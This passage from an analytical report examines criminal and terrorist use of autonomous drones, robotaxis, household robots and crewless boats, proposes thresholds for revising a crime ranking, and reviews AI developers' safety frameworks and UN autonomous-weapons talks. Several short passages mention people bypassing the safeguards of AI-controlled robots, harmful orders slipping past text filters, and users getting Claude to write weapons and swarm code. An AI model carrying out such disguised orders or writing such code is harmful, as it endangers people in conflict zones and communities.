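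The computer alone would be weak evidence, because Ukrainians have found the same type in several Russian weapons. The code and the missing antennas are stronger evidence, but the reports of them come from Ukrainian officials, and Ukraine is a party to the war. Bondar told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. If the drone was aiming for the propane tanks, it missed them.

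Weapons that choose their own targets have existed for decades. Israel's Harpy, in service since the 1990s, can find and attack radars by itself. It detects a radar by its transmissions, whereas the drones in these three cases had to recognise things by sight. The Russian one did so with a computer that costs a few hundred dollars.

In all three cases the software looked for a type of thing, such as a soldier, a vehicle or a tank of gas. Most criminals want to reach a particular rival, house or cell window, so the ability to hit any armoured vehicle in a field doesn't help them. Software that chooses targets by type would be more useful to terrorists who don't care which people die. But they already have guns and vehicles for that, as the CSIS brief on terrorism argued, and neither requires training a recognition system.

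### Looking for the same functions outside armies

No drone in the attacks counted earlier in Mexico, Colombia, Myanmar or the Middle East is confirmed to have chosen its own target, or even to have used terminal guidance. Several reports of non-state groups using "AI" and "swarms" sound close to this, so it helps to sort them by what the software did.

| Case | What the software did | Kind of use |
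|---|---|---|
| Islamic State's Khorasan branch, 2024 | Produced fake news bulletins | Propaganda |
| Suspect in the Delhi bombing, 2025 | Allegedly answered questions about making a weapon | Planning |
| Cell in Yemen that Anthropic banned | Helped write rocket and missile software | Design |
| Russian freelancers whom Anthropic banned | Helped write code for a swarm that could choose targets | Design, tested in simulation and on a workbench |
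| Houthi long-range drones | Followed a preset route | Control of the machine, without choosing a target |
| Swarm attacks in Colombia, 2026 | Unknown | Several drones under one command centre |

Only the Houthi drones are known to have been under software control during an attack, and they followed a preset route, which does not require AI. The Russian freelancers came closest to a machine that chooses its own targets, but there is no sign that they used it against anyone.

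Reports of offline AI tools among armed groups in the Sahel also need to be sorted by what the software does. "Offline" means that the software runs without an internet connection, so it could describe a chatbot on a laptop or guidance on a drone. Using a chatbot to plan an ambush is AI-assisted physical crime, and only software that steers the drone would be embodied AI. JNIM, the region's al-Qaeda affiliate, scouts with drones, which takes only a pilot and an ordinary camera drone.

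A lack of recorded cases tells us less about whether criminals use autonomy than about whether they use piloted drones. A fibre-optic drone leaves a cable across a field, and the UN could identify three such attacks in Colombia, but terminal guidance leaves no trace a villager would notice. Even in Zaporizhzhia, officials had to examine debris from several drones before they were sure what had happened. A cartel could already be using guidance in a few attacks without anyone outside the cartel knowing. Smugglers could also be using the route-following and tracking modes in consumer drones, which would not appear in prison records unless investigators read the flight logs.

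### How quickly armies' methods reach other groups

Autonomy may spread quickly because its components are easy to get. Bondar found that Ukrainian companies rely heavily on free software and small models, and sell guidance as separate units that fit many types of drone. Resellers got the Nvidia computer into Russia although Nvidia does not sell it there, and a gang in Mexico faces no such embargo. Islamic State had drone footage of a Syrian air base less than two years after DJI's first Phantom went on sale. Skills could also spread through people, since Colombian criminals have reportedly tried to place recruits at the front in Ukraine.

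Ruberry (2026), in *Experts warn of new terrorism threats from AI, drones*, reports that analysts think jihadist groups can no longer mount an attack like those of 11 September 2001, but that advanced technology poses equally dangerous threats. This is a warning about what could happen, and so far some armed groups have adopted drones quickly and others slowly. Colombian groups began using bomb-dropping drones in large numbers only in 2024, seven or eight years after Islamic State used them in Mosul.

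Guidance may also be harder to copy than a drone that drops a bomb. Bondar reports that rivals can copy a drone's hardware within weeks, but that encryption makes the software slower to copy. One manufacturer needs several weeks to a month to adapt its system to each new type of drone. However, some systems are not encrypted, including the Russian computer in Zaporizhzhia.

Even armies have trouble producing autonomous drones at scale. Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that the United States could not do so quickly, because substitutes for Chinese parts do not yet exist and it would need a far larger manufacturing base. It adds that software-only AI tools are simpler to build and scale, which supports the general explanation for why digital misuse came first. But the parts shortage affects an army that wants hundreds of thousands of drones and won't buy Chinese parts, so it would not stop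 a cartel from ordering those parts for 20 drones.

Lack of demand is the better reason to expect criminals to adopt autonomous drones slowly. Smugglers already deliver to prison cell windows by remote control, and cartels use human-piloted drones to drive people out of villages. Autonomy is worth paying for only where remote control fails. It fails most often in the war in Ukraine, but that war has also produced a cheap way to keep pilots in control, using fiber-optic cables that replace the radio link.

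Terminal guidance is the most likely exception. It costs a few hundred dollars at most, leaves a person to choose the target, and helps most when pilots are unskilled and the target moves or has a jammer. Those conditions fit guerrillas attacking an army patrol in Colombia much better than a prison smuggler or a man with a grudge. The Colombian government is buying jammers for its bases, which will make both cables and guidance more attractive to the groups that attack them. Guerrillas with skilled pilots will probably choose cables first, because cables are already in use there and leave pilots in control. Groups that cannot find such pilots have more reason to buy guidance.

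## Checking driverless cars and ground robots

The UCL delegates rated only one machine crime high, the use of driverless vehicles as weapons, and rated drones lower. Driverless taxis are now an ordinary service in several American cities. Alphabet's Waymo, the largest operator, quadrupled its trips in 2025 and planned to reach a million paid rides a week by the end of 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026). In November it was giving more than half a million a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). An offender in those cities can now summon a car that drives itself, which almost nobody could do in 2019.

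### Looking for a driverless attack

Jenkins and Butterworth (2025), in *Update on Vehicle Rammings*, count 324 attacks worldwide since 1964 in which someone drove a vehicle at members of the public. Rodde and Olmstead (2025), in *Into the Crowd*, count 18 terrorist rammings in Western countries between January 2014 and March 2025, which killed 152 people. Nine of those attackers used their own vehicle, seven rented one and two stole one. Neither study describes an attack by a driverless vehicle.

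However, driverless cars are still too rare for us to expect any in these lists. Jenkins and Butterworth count 85 American attacks since 2013, or about seven a year. The United States has nearly 300 million registered vehicles. Even if 10,000 of those were driverless and attackers picked vehicles at random, they would use a driverless one about once every 4,000 years. The database also leaves out attacks on people the attacker knew, so it would not include a man who used a driverless car to attack his former wife.

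The closest recorded plot to a driverless car attack was by Farhad Salah, an Islamic State supporter in Sheffield, England. Police arrested him in December 2017, and a court later jailed him for 15 years. The National's *Man jailed for 15 years for remote-controlled car terror plot in UK* reports that he planned to use a car filled with explosives and that police stopped him at an early stage. Bielby (2019), in *Terrorists Look to Drones and Driverless Cars to Avoid Martyrdom*, treats the case as a sign of terrorists' interest in driverless cars. But a person would have steered Salah's car by remote control, so the case belongs with piloted drones.

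### Why attackers still drive themselves

Rodde and Olmstead call vehicle ramming a "low-skill and low-tech" method. Most adults can drive, and preparing an attack usually involves no crime that police could notice. The man who killed 86 people in Nice in 2016 rented his truck for a few thousand euros.

Driverless software could give such an attacker one real benefit, his own survival. Jenkins and Butterworth found that 96 of 350 attackers died, or about 27%, and most of the others could expect a long prison sentence. They suggest that this is why rammings have not multiplied as airline hijackings did. There were 84 hijackings in 1969 alone, and no hijacker died that year or the year before. About 18% died in 1972, and hijackings then fell steeply. Airports began screening all passengers at about the same time, so the risk of death can't explain the whole decline. Still, if fear of death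 holds rammings down, a driverless car would weaken that restraint, which is the best argument for the delegates' high rating.

But it applies to only a minority of attackers. In the rich countries that Jenkins and Butterworth studied most closely, 77% of attacks had no known motive or came from someone who seemed mentally disturbed. In July 2025 a man drove into a crowd outside a Hollywood nightclub and injured at least 37 people, reportedly after another venue had thrown him out. Someone acting in that kind of anger uses the car he already has. A driverless car would instead help planners like Salah, who would still have to worry about arrest.

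A robotaxi is also a poor weapon, because the passenger chooses only the destination and the company can stop the car. In March 2024 a man got into the driver's seat of a Waymo in Los Angeles and could not make it drive. According to the LAPD's *Suspect Arrested in Attempt Vehicle Theft of Fully Autonomous Ride-Hailing Service Vehicle* (2024), a company representative told him over the car's speaker to get out and then called the police, who arrested him.

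An attacker would therefore have to take control of the car from its software. The NIS Cooperation Group's *Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026), a security assessment by EU governments, found no recorded attack directly on a vehicle's onboard AI. It adds that such an attack would be hard to prove, and the experts it consulted thought one was plausible.

Researchers have gone further than criminals in hacking cars. In 2015 two of them showed that they could interfere with a connected car's steering and brakes from a distance, and the manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles. When that many cars share a flaw, one discovery could spread the way software crimes do, unlike a burglar's technique. But finding such a flaw takes rare skill, and several of the EU assessment's 14 top risks concern foreign governments putting pressure on suppliers, not crime. The assessment examined 107 risks,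 and experts rated none of those with "critical" impact above "medium" for likelihood.

An FBI report from 2014 warned that driverless cars could become a "lethal weapon", according to Carsales, but twelve years later there is no known case of such an attack. William Allchorn, a policing researcher quoted in The European Conservative's *UN Warns of AI Use by Terrorists Creating New Threats*, puts the likelihood of co-ordinated attacks with hijacked or home-made autonomous vehicles within five to ten years at "moderate to high". His forecast is hard to check because it would fit a single attack and arguably none at all.

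### What offenders have done with robotaxis

Criminals have used robotaxis mainly as taxis.

| Case | What the car did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, 2025 | Carried a suspected grocery-store robber away | Police followed the car and arrested him |
| San Francisco, January 2026 | Took a burglar to a yoga studio, waited, and drove him away | No arrest nearly six months later |
| San Mateo, July 2026 | Carried two 15-year-olds who were allegedly drinking and firing toy guns | Waymo disabled the car and called police, who released them to their parents |

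The San Francisco burglar struck at about four in the morning, took less than three minutes and put a load of activewear in the boot of a Waymo. According to Fox News' *Thief uses Waymo as a getaway car*, the account details did not lead police to a suspect, though Waymo should have been able to identify him. Its cars have 29 cameras, and The Independent's *Burglary suspect makes escape in self-driving Waymo* (2026) notes that riders need a credit card. Under its privacy policy, Waymo also collects phone numbers and device identifiers. But detectives filed their warrant months later, when the company no longer had the interior video and had blurred the faces in the exterior footage for privacy.

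Police found the Los Angeles suspect still in the car, and the Latin Times describes four patrol cars tailing him. A robotaxi thus works poorly as a getaway car if police learn of it within minutes, though surprisingly well if they wait for months. In the San Mateo case, police did not have to find the car because the company reported its own passengers, as NPR's *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* (2026) describes.

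The San Francisco burglary counts as a crime with an autonomous machine because software drove the car during the crime. It reaches the second step on the ladder of autonomy, a set route to a destination that a person picked. Yet AI contributed very little, since the burglar could have had a friend drive him, taken a taxi or driven his own car. The robotaxi's advantage was that it had no driver who might remember his face, though it would stop at red lights during the getaway.

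*Suspected Thief Flees Scene In Waymo With Stolen Goods From Marina Yoga* (Maxwell, 2026) mentions a CNN investigation that found other reports of getaways by Waymo. If there were 50 a year, that would be one in every 520,000 rides, given Waymo's half a million rides a week. The number of getaways will grow as the service does, so a chart of "autonomous vehicle crime" based on them would mostly reflect the number of robotaxis.

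Robotaxis have so far caused more trouble by accident than through criminal misuse. Axios' *Austin shooting puts spotlight on Waymo* (2026) reports that a Waymo robotaxi blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting until a police officer got into the robotaxi and moved it. Austin had received complaints about 172 incidents with Waymos since July 2024.

### Robot dogs, humanoids and the burglar robot

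The burglar robot that the delegates rated low had to fit through a letterbox and then fetch keys or open a door. Robots on sale can't reliably do either, and most are far too big for the letterbox. But robots have become cheap. The Chinese company Unitree sells a robot dog from about $1,600, and in July 2025 it introduced a humanoid at $5,900. That October, 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 household humanoid and planned to have its staff steer the robot remotely through chores it had not learned.

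Sales of humanoid robots are still small. The research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 worldwide in 2025. Ukraine alone planned to buy almost 350 times as many FPV drones that year.

Ground robots' main weakness is their hands. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest in which software controlled a simulated robot through 50 household tasks, the winners scored 26%, including partial credit for unfinished tasks. Newer systems probably do better, but errors add up quickly in a long task. A robot that gets each step right 90% of the time would complete a ten-step burglary only 35% of the time. If it got each step right 99% of the time, it would complete the burglary 90% of the time.

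A failed burglary is also worse for a robot's owner than for someone who employs a human burglar. A person who can't open a door can walk away, but a stuck robot stays in the house with a serial number on it. If a thief lost a $5,900 humanoid on one job in ten, he would pay an average of $590 a job for the machine alone. He could instead hire a teenager, who can also climb stairs. There seems to be no documented burglary by a robot dog or a humanoid.

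In 2024 Australia's public broadcaster reported that strangers had taken over Ecovacs robot vacuum cleaners in several American homes, driven them around and shouted racist abuse through their speakers. The offenders used machines the victims had already bought and brought home, so they didn't have to pay for a robot, get it inside or risk losing it.

This weakens one of the delegates' reasons for rating burglar robots low, that each robot could help with only one small local crime. Someone who finds a flaw in a popular household robot may be able to reach thousands of homes from abroad. For now they would gain a camera, a speaker and wheels, so the crime would be spying or harassment. Theft would need a robot that can open a door from the inside, and few homes have one.

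### What the research on embodied AI has shown

Perlo and colleagues, in a 2025 paper, and Sinha and colleagues, in one from September 2026, both list deliberate misuse among the risks of embodied AI, but most of the harm they can document is of other kinds. Perlo and colleagues cite reports that industrial injuries rose after companies brought in AI-controlled robots, and these were accidents. Sinha and colleagues cite a Roomba vacuum cleaner that recorded a woman on the toilet in 2020.

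Researchers have found that people can circumvent the safeguards of AI-controlled robots, including some already on sale. A robot may therefore accept a harmful order, but circumventing its safeguards doesn't improve its physical abilities, so it may not carry out the order well enough to be worth a criminal's money.

The rest is about what might happen. Sinha and colleagues say they discuss "notional systems". Their main example is an imagined home robot, and the misuse they consider ranges from users testing its limits for fun to attackers turning it into a weapon. Perlo and colleagues look further ahead, to robots that watch people around the clock for a government or company, or even take part in a coup. These are reasonable subjects for safety research, since designers can fix a robot more cheaply before selling it in large numbers, but they don't belong in a list of incidents.

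Europol's scenarios for 2035 have the same standing. Tangermann's *Police Warn of Robot Crime Wave* quotes Denis Niezgoda of the warehouse-robot company Locus Robotics, who expects technical and regulatory barriers to keep the more extreme ones from coming true by then. His company sells robots, so he has a reason to be reassuring, but the contest scores and sales figures support his view.

### Smuggling boats without a crew

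Crewless boats look more useful to organised crime than any legged robot. In July 2022 Spanish police announced that they had seized three uncrewed underwater craft, each built to carry up to 200 kilos of drugs. In July 2025 the Colombian navy seized a crewless semi-submersible, a vessel that travels mostly below the surface, fitted with a satellite internet antenna. It was empty, and the navy believed traffickers were testing it. It could have held about 1.5 tonnes of cocaine, as much as 75 flights by the drones that carry 20 kilos at a time from Morocco to Spain.

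Neither vessel is known to have used AI. A satellite link lets a person on shore steer, and if the boat held its own course between points, it did what yacht autopilots have done for decades. That would put it on the second step of the ladder at most.

Removing the crew saves little money. At an assumed $20,000 a kilo, 1.5 tonnes of cocaine is worth $30 million. If having nobody aboard to fix the engine raised the chance of losing the boat by one percentage point, the average loss would rise by $300,000 a trip, probably more than the crew's wages. A crewless boat makes sense mainly for traffickers who worry about what a captured crew would tell the police. Better software could make crewless boats more worthwhile by preventing breakdowns or bringing damaged boats home, and neither requires autonomous decision-making.

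## Setting the thresholds that would change the ranking

A threshold for revising the ranking of AI crimes should specify which obstacle a new machine removes for criminals. In 2019 a threat analyst might reasonably have promised to revise the ranking once anyone could summon a driverless car. People can now do that in several American cities, and offenders have mostly used the cars as taxis. The threshold would have been a poor one because nearly all vehicle attackers could already drive.

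A capability threshold is a level of performance, price or ease of use at which an analyst should revise the ranking. For the threshold to be useful, the analyst has to specify the barrier that would fall and a sign that people outside the criminal group could see.

### Running the formula again

The UCL workshop's formula adds achievability to defeatability and harm to profit, then takes the smaller sum. This table starts with the invented scores used earlier, then shows how they would change if attack drones became cheaper and easier to use, and if they also became harder to stop.

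| | Achievability | Defeatability | Sum of the two | Harm + profit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack drones, starting scores | 0 | −1 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Cheaper and easier to use | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Also harder to stop | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Tailored phishing | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

In the second row the drones are as achievable as phishing but still rank well below it, so in this example cheaper and easier machines are not enough while defences hold. If only achievability changed, it would have to reach 2.2, more than two standard deviations above the average crime, for the drones to match phishing. Weaker defences alone are not enough either. If only defeatability rose to 0.5, the drones would score 0.5, still below phishing.

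A development that changes both achievability and defeatability therefore matters more than one that changes only one of them by a large amount. A fall in the price of drones affects only achievability. Terminal guidance affects both, because it lets a less skilled pilot hit a target and jamming the radio link no longer stops the drone at the end of its flight. Defenders can also cancel a gain. If drones became easier to use but cheap nets pushed defeatability down to −2, the score would be −1 again.

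Drones can't score above 2 here unless harm or profit also rises. One person launching many drones at once could raise harm, so that threshold matters even where drones are already easy to use and hard to stop.

The scores are partly linked because the workshop standardised them. Raising one of 18 crimes by 1 lifts the average by about 0.06, which slightly lowers the other crimes' scores. Phishing would keep its 1.2, though, because its score is set by harm and profit. A bigger problem is that nobody knows how many points a $100 guidance unit is worth. The formula can show which combinations of changes would matter, but finding out whether they have happened requires evidence from actual events.

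### Six candidate thresholds

The first five signs would move machine crime up the ranking, and the last would move it down. They are proposals, and an analyst with better local data should replace them.

| Threshold | Barrier it moves | Crimes affected most | Observable sign | Present distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable flight to a target without a pilot or link, on ordinary commercial parts | Skill and defence | Attacks on guarded or moving targets | Wreckage from criminal attacks contains a recognition computer but no antenna or cable | Close for armies, with no confirmed criminal case |
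| One person running many machines | Labour, and the limit on harm | Raids on bases and villages, bulk smuggling | Court evidence of one operator flying several drones at once | Software exists, but FPV crews in Ukraine still number three to six |
| AI agents that give non-engineers working robot software | Skill | Crimes that need functions no manufacturer sells | Offenders without engineers use machines that run software an AI model wrote | Close for connecting to a robot, far for precise control |
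| Ground robots that handle objects, at consumer prices | Achievability | Burglary, theft, sabotage indoors | Ordinary buyers leave robots alone to open unfamiliar doors | Far on reliability, closer on price |
| Loss of traceability | Risk of arrest | Smuggling, stalking, one-off attacks | Police recover drones but identify fewer of their pilots | Partial, since offenders ignore registration rules |
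| Defences cheap enough to deploy widely | Defence, in the other direction | Prison deliveries, attacks on crowds and bases | Successful flights fall without moving to the next site | Close for prisons, far for streets and villages |

The first threshold is the nearest, but the lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence of how near it is. If guerrillas in Colombia used guidance in 5% of their attacks and investigators recognised it one time in ten, the 121 attacks that the UN listed for January to May 2026 would yield an average of 0.6 confirmed cases, with a 55% chance of none. If investigators recognised guidance half the time, the chance of finding none would drop to about 5%. Funding the examination of wreckage would therefore do more to show how near the threshold is than compiling a longer list of attacks.

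Groups are more likely to cross this threshold by buying guidance units than by using AI models. In Anthropic's simulated tests, the best model's software still got roughly a third of its flights within five metres of the destination when satellite positioning dropped out. When the simulation instead gave the drone a false position that drifted slowly, every model did poorly.

A fall in the price of a prison drop could be an early sign of the second threshold. The London gang's leader received about £600 a drop, most of which paid for people's time. If fees fell sharply while loads stayed the same size, each person might be running more drones, or more pilots might be competing for the work, so the analyst would still need court evidence to tell which. The software is ahead of criminal use. By early 2025, a Ukrainian company called Swarmer had developed a system that let one person control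 up to seven drones.

The third threshold is hard to place because Anthropic's tests measured models working alone. A person with modest skills and a modest model might cross it before any model does alone. A better test would be a randomised trial in which novices write flight software for a harmless task in simulation, half with a chatbot and half with only the internet. Researchers have already run such trials in biology.

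Ground robots would have to become both affordable and reliable to change the ranking, and criminals are unlikely to be the first to find out that they have. Hotels, care homes and warehouses have far more use for a robot that can open an unfamiliar door and bring back the right object. When they let such robots work unsupervised, the risk of burglary by robot will be worth reassessing.

The fifth threshold depends on the share of recovered drones that led police to a pilot, a figure few forces publish. The number of drones seized is no substitute, because a force could seize more every year and still catch fewer pilots.

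Cheap defence is the only threshold that defenders can deliberately reach. English prisons spent about £1.2 million a site on grilles, netting and similar work in 2025-26. At that price, protecting 1,000 markets and squares would cost £1.2 billion, and an attacker could still choose an unprotected one.

### How earlier forecasts have done

Forecasters have been predicting crime by machine for more than a decade, so their record gives some idea of how much to trust the distances in the table. In the newest prediction, *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the ICRC expects autonomous weapons to spread like any other weapon, and armed groups and criminal organisations to use them unlawfully.

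| Forecast | Made in | Deadline | Record by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars could become lethal weapons (FBI) | 2014 | None | No known attack |
| One person will direct many drones, and attackers will need less skill (Brundage and colleagues) | 2018 | About 2023 | Drone attacks spread, but people flew nearly all the drones |
| Driverless vehicles are the most worrying machine crime (UCL workshop) | 2019 | About 2034 | Driverless taxis arrived, but no attack with one |
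| Ukraine will set off a new burst of drone terrorism, with FPV drones, mass launches and AI-assisted targeting | 2025 | None | Attacks rose steeply in Latin America, mostly with older methods |
| Waymo will give a million paid rides a week | 2026 | End of 2026 | More than half a million in November |
| Armed groups and criminals will use autonomous weapons (ICRC) | 2026 | None | No confirmed case |

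These forecasters were more accurate about the spread of drones than about AI's part in it. In early 2025, for example, some observers thought true drone swarms might appear in Ukraine within the year, but in June 2026 CSIS still counted one pilot for each drone in an FPV strike crew.

Forecasts have also tended to predict advances in robots too early, and have sometimes predicted advances in software too late. Elon Musk said in April 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year, but in 2020 it had none. In a 2016 survey, machine-learning researchers gave AI even odds of outdoing people at writing high-school essays by 2026 and at working in retail by 2031. Chatbots were writing good essays by 2023, but no robot on sale in 2026 can do a shop assistant's whole job. Two examples are limited evidence, and driverless taxis did eventually arrive, but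 the examples suggest adding some years to any date that depends on robot hands and subtracting some from any date that depends only on software.

Half of the forecasts in the table have no deadline, so nothing can show them to be wrong. A small change would make the ICRC's testable. It could say, for example, that by the end of 2028 investigators in at least one country will publish physical evidence that a criminal organisation used a weapon that chose its own target. The ICRC was writing to persuade governments to negotiate, and a prediction with a date and a number would have hurt that effort if it failed.

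### What AI developers' safety rules cover

Large AI developers publish safety frameworks that name the dangerous capabilities they will test for and the safeguards they will add if a model has them. At the end of 2025, the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind mainly covered chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. None set a threshold for conventional weapons or robots. Companies revise these documents often, so the current versions may differ.

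The omission follows from the scale of harm the frameworks address. OpenAI's 2025 version, for example, covered harms such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Armed drones killed 21 people in Colombia in the first five months of 2026, which is a serious crime problem but far below that scale.

Developers therefore cover conventional weapons under their ordinary usage rules, which they enforce by monitoring accounts and blocking requests. After its investigators found people using Claude for weapons work, Anthropic added classifiers that scan requests and block those related to weapons development. It expects them to be imperfect because the same engineering has civilian uses. For example, code that keeps a drone's camera on a moving cyclist looks much like code that keeps a weapon aimed at a moving car.

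Classifiers also don't stop a group that uses a downloaded model. Anthropic found that the downloadable Chinese models it tested were behind the best American ones, and warned against mistaking that gap for safety. Even if a developer's filters were perfect, the third threshold could still be crossed with a capable model that anyone can download.

A model that refuses to write weapons code can still carry out a harmful order when it controls a household robot, because text filters do not catch orders given in innocent words. The robot's manufacturer has to deal with this, through limits on force and speed or a stop button. Researchers have already bypassed the safeguards of some robots on sale.

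The argument for including conventional weapons in the frameworks is that testing would give warning. Anthropic has built suitable tests, and they separate strong models from weak ones. But the tests don't measure how much a model helps a person, and a group can already buy guidance for a few hundred dollars. A rule that held back a model because it could write drone software would also keep it from farmers, surveyors and rescue teams. Regular testing with published results seems worthwhile now, but a threshold that blocks release would be hard to justify until someone shows that models give armed groups more than the market does.

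### What the UN talks could reach

On 21 November 2026, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 members, gave a group of experts two years to draft international rules on autonomous weapons. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), they put off deciding whether the rules will be legally binding. The conference decides by consensus, and the United States and Russia opposed a mandate for a binding treaty. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to a binding instrument. The Swiss ambassador who presided called the outcome a significant step forward, while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding law.

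Most drones that criminals use would fall outside the rules, whatever form the rules take. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) examines the description that the experts had agreed on in September. The description covers weapons and components that together can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without a human operator intervening. A prison delivery drone is not a weapon, and the pilot of a fibre-optic FPV drone identifies, selects and engages the target. Terminal guidance probably falls outside the description too when a person has picked the particular vehicle, because the software then only follows and hits it.

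*Rolling text* (2025), an earlier draft from the UN's group of experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), specified that a weapon still counts as such a system if a person sets the parameters of its targets. So a drone told to hit any truck in a field would count, but one told to hit a particular truck probably would not. The Russian drone that struck the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia seems to count, because it had a list of target types.

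The description could also be very broad. EJIL: Talk! points out that the word "capable", and the phrase about components "operating together", might cover sensors and computers that could feed data to a weapon, even if they don't. Governments might then have to review such equipment under the laws of war, but an electronics shop would not have to ask who is buying a small computer.

The rules also bind only some people, because the laws of war apply only in armed conflict. They may cover guerrillas who attack the Colombian army, but they do not cover a gang flying drugs into an English prison or a man bombing a former girlfriend's house. Those people are already breaking ordinary criminal law, and a treaty would do little more to deter them.

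The rules could still reach criminals indirectly, through governments. The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025, which the experts have since revised, tells states to stop and punish violations by people under their jurisdiction. It also tells them not to make or transfer autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully, and to ensure that weapons can be switched off in time or can disable themselves. If governments complied, there would be fewer such weapons to steal or buy from corrupt soldiers, and a stolen one might be less useful. This would mainly affect the crime that the UCL delegates called military robots in criminal hands, and would do much less about drones assembled from consumer parts.

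The draft omits the provision most relevant to crime, a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly. The ICRC calls for this ban in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), partly because such weapons could spread beyond armed conflict and serve criminal or terrorist purposes. Most criminals who plan attacks want to attack people, so weapons built to recognise tanks or radars would be of limited use to them.

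The ICRC's advocacy paper cites blinding lasers, which governments banned before their use became widespread, as evidence that early rules work. The comparison is encouraging for armies but weaker for criminals, because blinding lasers were specialised weapons with few makers, whereas cameras, small computers and recognition software are ordinary products. Landmine treaties have greatly reduced armies' use of mines, but armed groups still make their own.

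Time is also short. The experts will meet during 2027 and 2028, and governments will decide only after that whether to make the text binding. ACLED's count of drone attacks in Colombia rose from one to 149 in about the same length of time, between 2023 and 2025.

### How thresholds can mislead

Analysts who wait for a spectacular case will probably revise the ranking too late and by too much. They will be late because a group is likely to use a new method many times in remote places before using it in front of cameras. They will revise too far because a single autonomous attack in a capital city would dominate the news without showing that the method was cheap, reliable or available to anyone else. The attack on the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, for example, revealed more about what Russia was willing to launch than about what a cartel could buy. Two or three well-examined cases from different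 groups would justify a change better than one famous case.

Counting piloted drones as AI creates another kind of false alarm. By the ministry's figures, "effective" drone attacks in Colombia rose more than fivefold between 2024 and 2025. An analyst who counted them as AI crime would report a sharp rise in physical misuse of AI, though no one has shown that AI played any part. Leaving piloted drones out is also a mistake, because a police chief whose officers are under attack needs to know about them whether or not AI was involved. A ranking can avoid both errors by giving each crime two entries, one for the harm it does and one for how much of that harm depends on AI.

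Crossing a threshold doesn't mean that crime will follow. The thresholds describe what offenders could do, and someone who wants to hurt people can use a car instead of a drone. Analysts should also write down their thresholds in advance, with a date for checking them. Otherwise they can easily decide after each new case that the real threshold was higher, or that an earlier event had already crossed it.

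### One ranking or several

A single national ranking averages places that have little in common. In this invented example, attack drones have the same harm and profit scores everywhere, totaling 2, but the other scores depend on the setting.

| Setting | Achievability | Defeatability | Score for attack drones | Compared with phishing at 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclosed site with nets | 0 | −1 | −1 | Well below |
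| Open crowd in a country at peace | 0 | 1 | 1 | Just below |
| Contested village, attacked by a group with trained pilots | 1.5 | 1 | 2 | Above |
| Average of the three | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.83 | Below |

The average is wrong for all three. It would tell the prison governor to worry too much and the villagers to worry too little.

The type of offender matters as much as the place. This second table gives a judgement for each of five types, based on the evidence in earlier sections. The middle column includes crimes with piloted machines, because leaving them out would hide most of what these offenders do.

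| Offender | Larger threat now | Threshold to watch first |
|---|---|---|
| Online fraud networks | Software, by a wide margin | None of the six, since they hardly need machines |
| Prison smugglers | Machines, with almost no AI | Cheap defences |
| Cartels and guerrillas fighting over territory | Machines, nearly all piloted | Flight without a pilot or link |
| Terrorist cells in countries at peace | Software, for propaganda and planning | One person running many machines |
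| Lone offenders with a personal target | Software, for finding and harassing people | Loss of traceability |

Separate rankings suit the people who have to act on them, since a prison service can do little about voice cloning, or a bank about drones. Separate rankings also make errors easier to find, because English prison data can disprove a claim about drones at English prisons, while a claim about drones in general is hard to disprove.

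But a single list also has advantages. A finance minister has one budget, and somebody has to decide whether the next £10 million goes to netting or to fraud investigators. If every agency keeps its own ranking, each will put its own problem at the top and no one will have to compare them. Separate lists also encourage people to treat the settings as isolated, although offenders and methods move between them. Colombian soldiers learned to fly drones in Ukraine, and Mexican cartels are reportedly hiring them. A police force that looked only at its own city's ranking would miss this movement.

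The small number of cases is also an argument for the single list. Dividing a few dozen well-documented cases among five types of offender and several settings leaves some groups with one case or none. The White House plot would be almost the only case in its group, and the ranking would shift with each new arrest.

These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because choosing defences for a particular place requires a ranking of the threats there, while dividing money between places requires a single list based on total harm. That total should be the sum of the estimated harm in each setting, taking into account how many people live or work there. Averaging the ranks would give a village of 500 people the same weight as a city of five million. Adding up the harm would also let a ministry see which setting was responsible for a drone threat's position, and so which threshold would change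 it.
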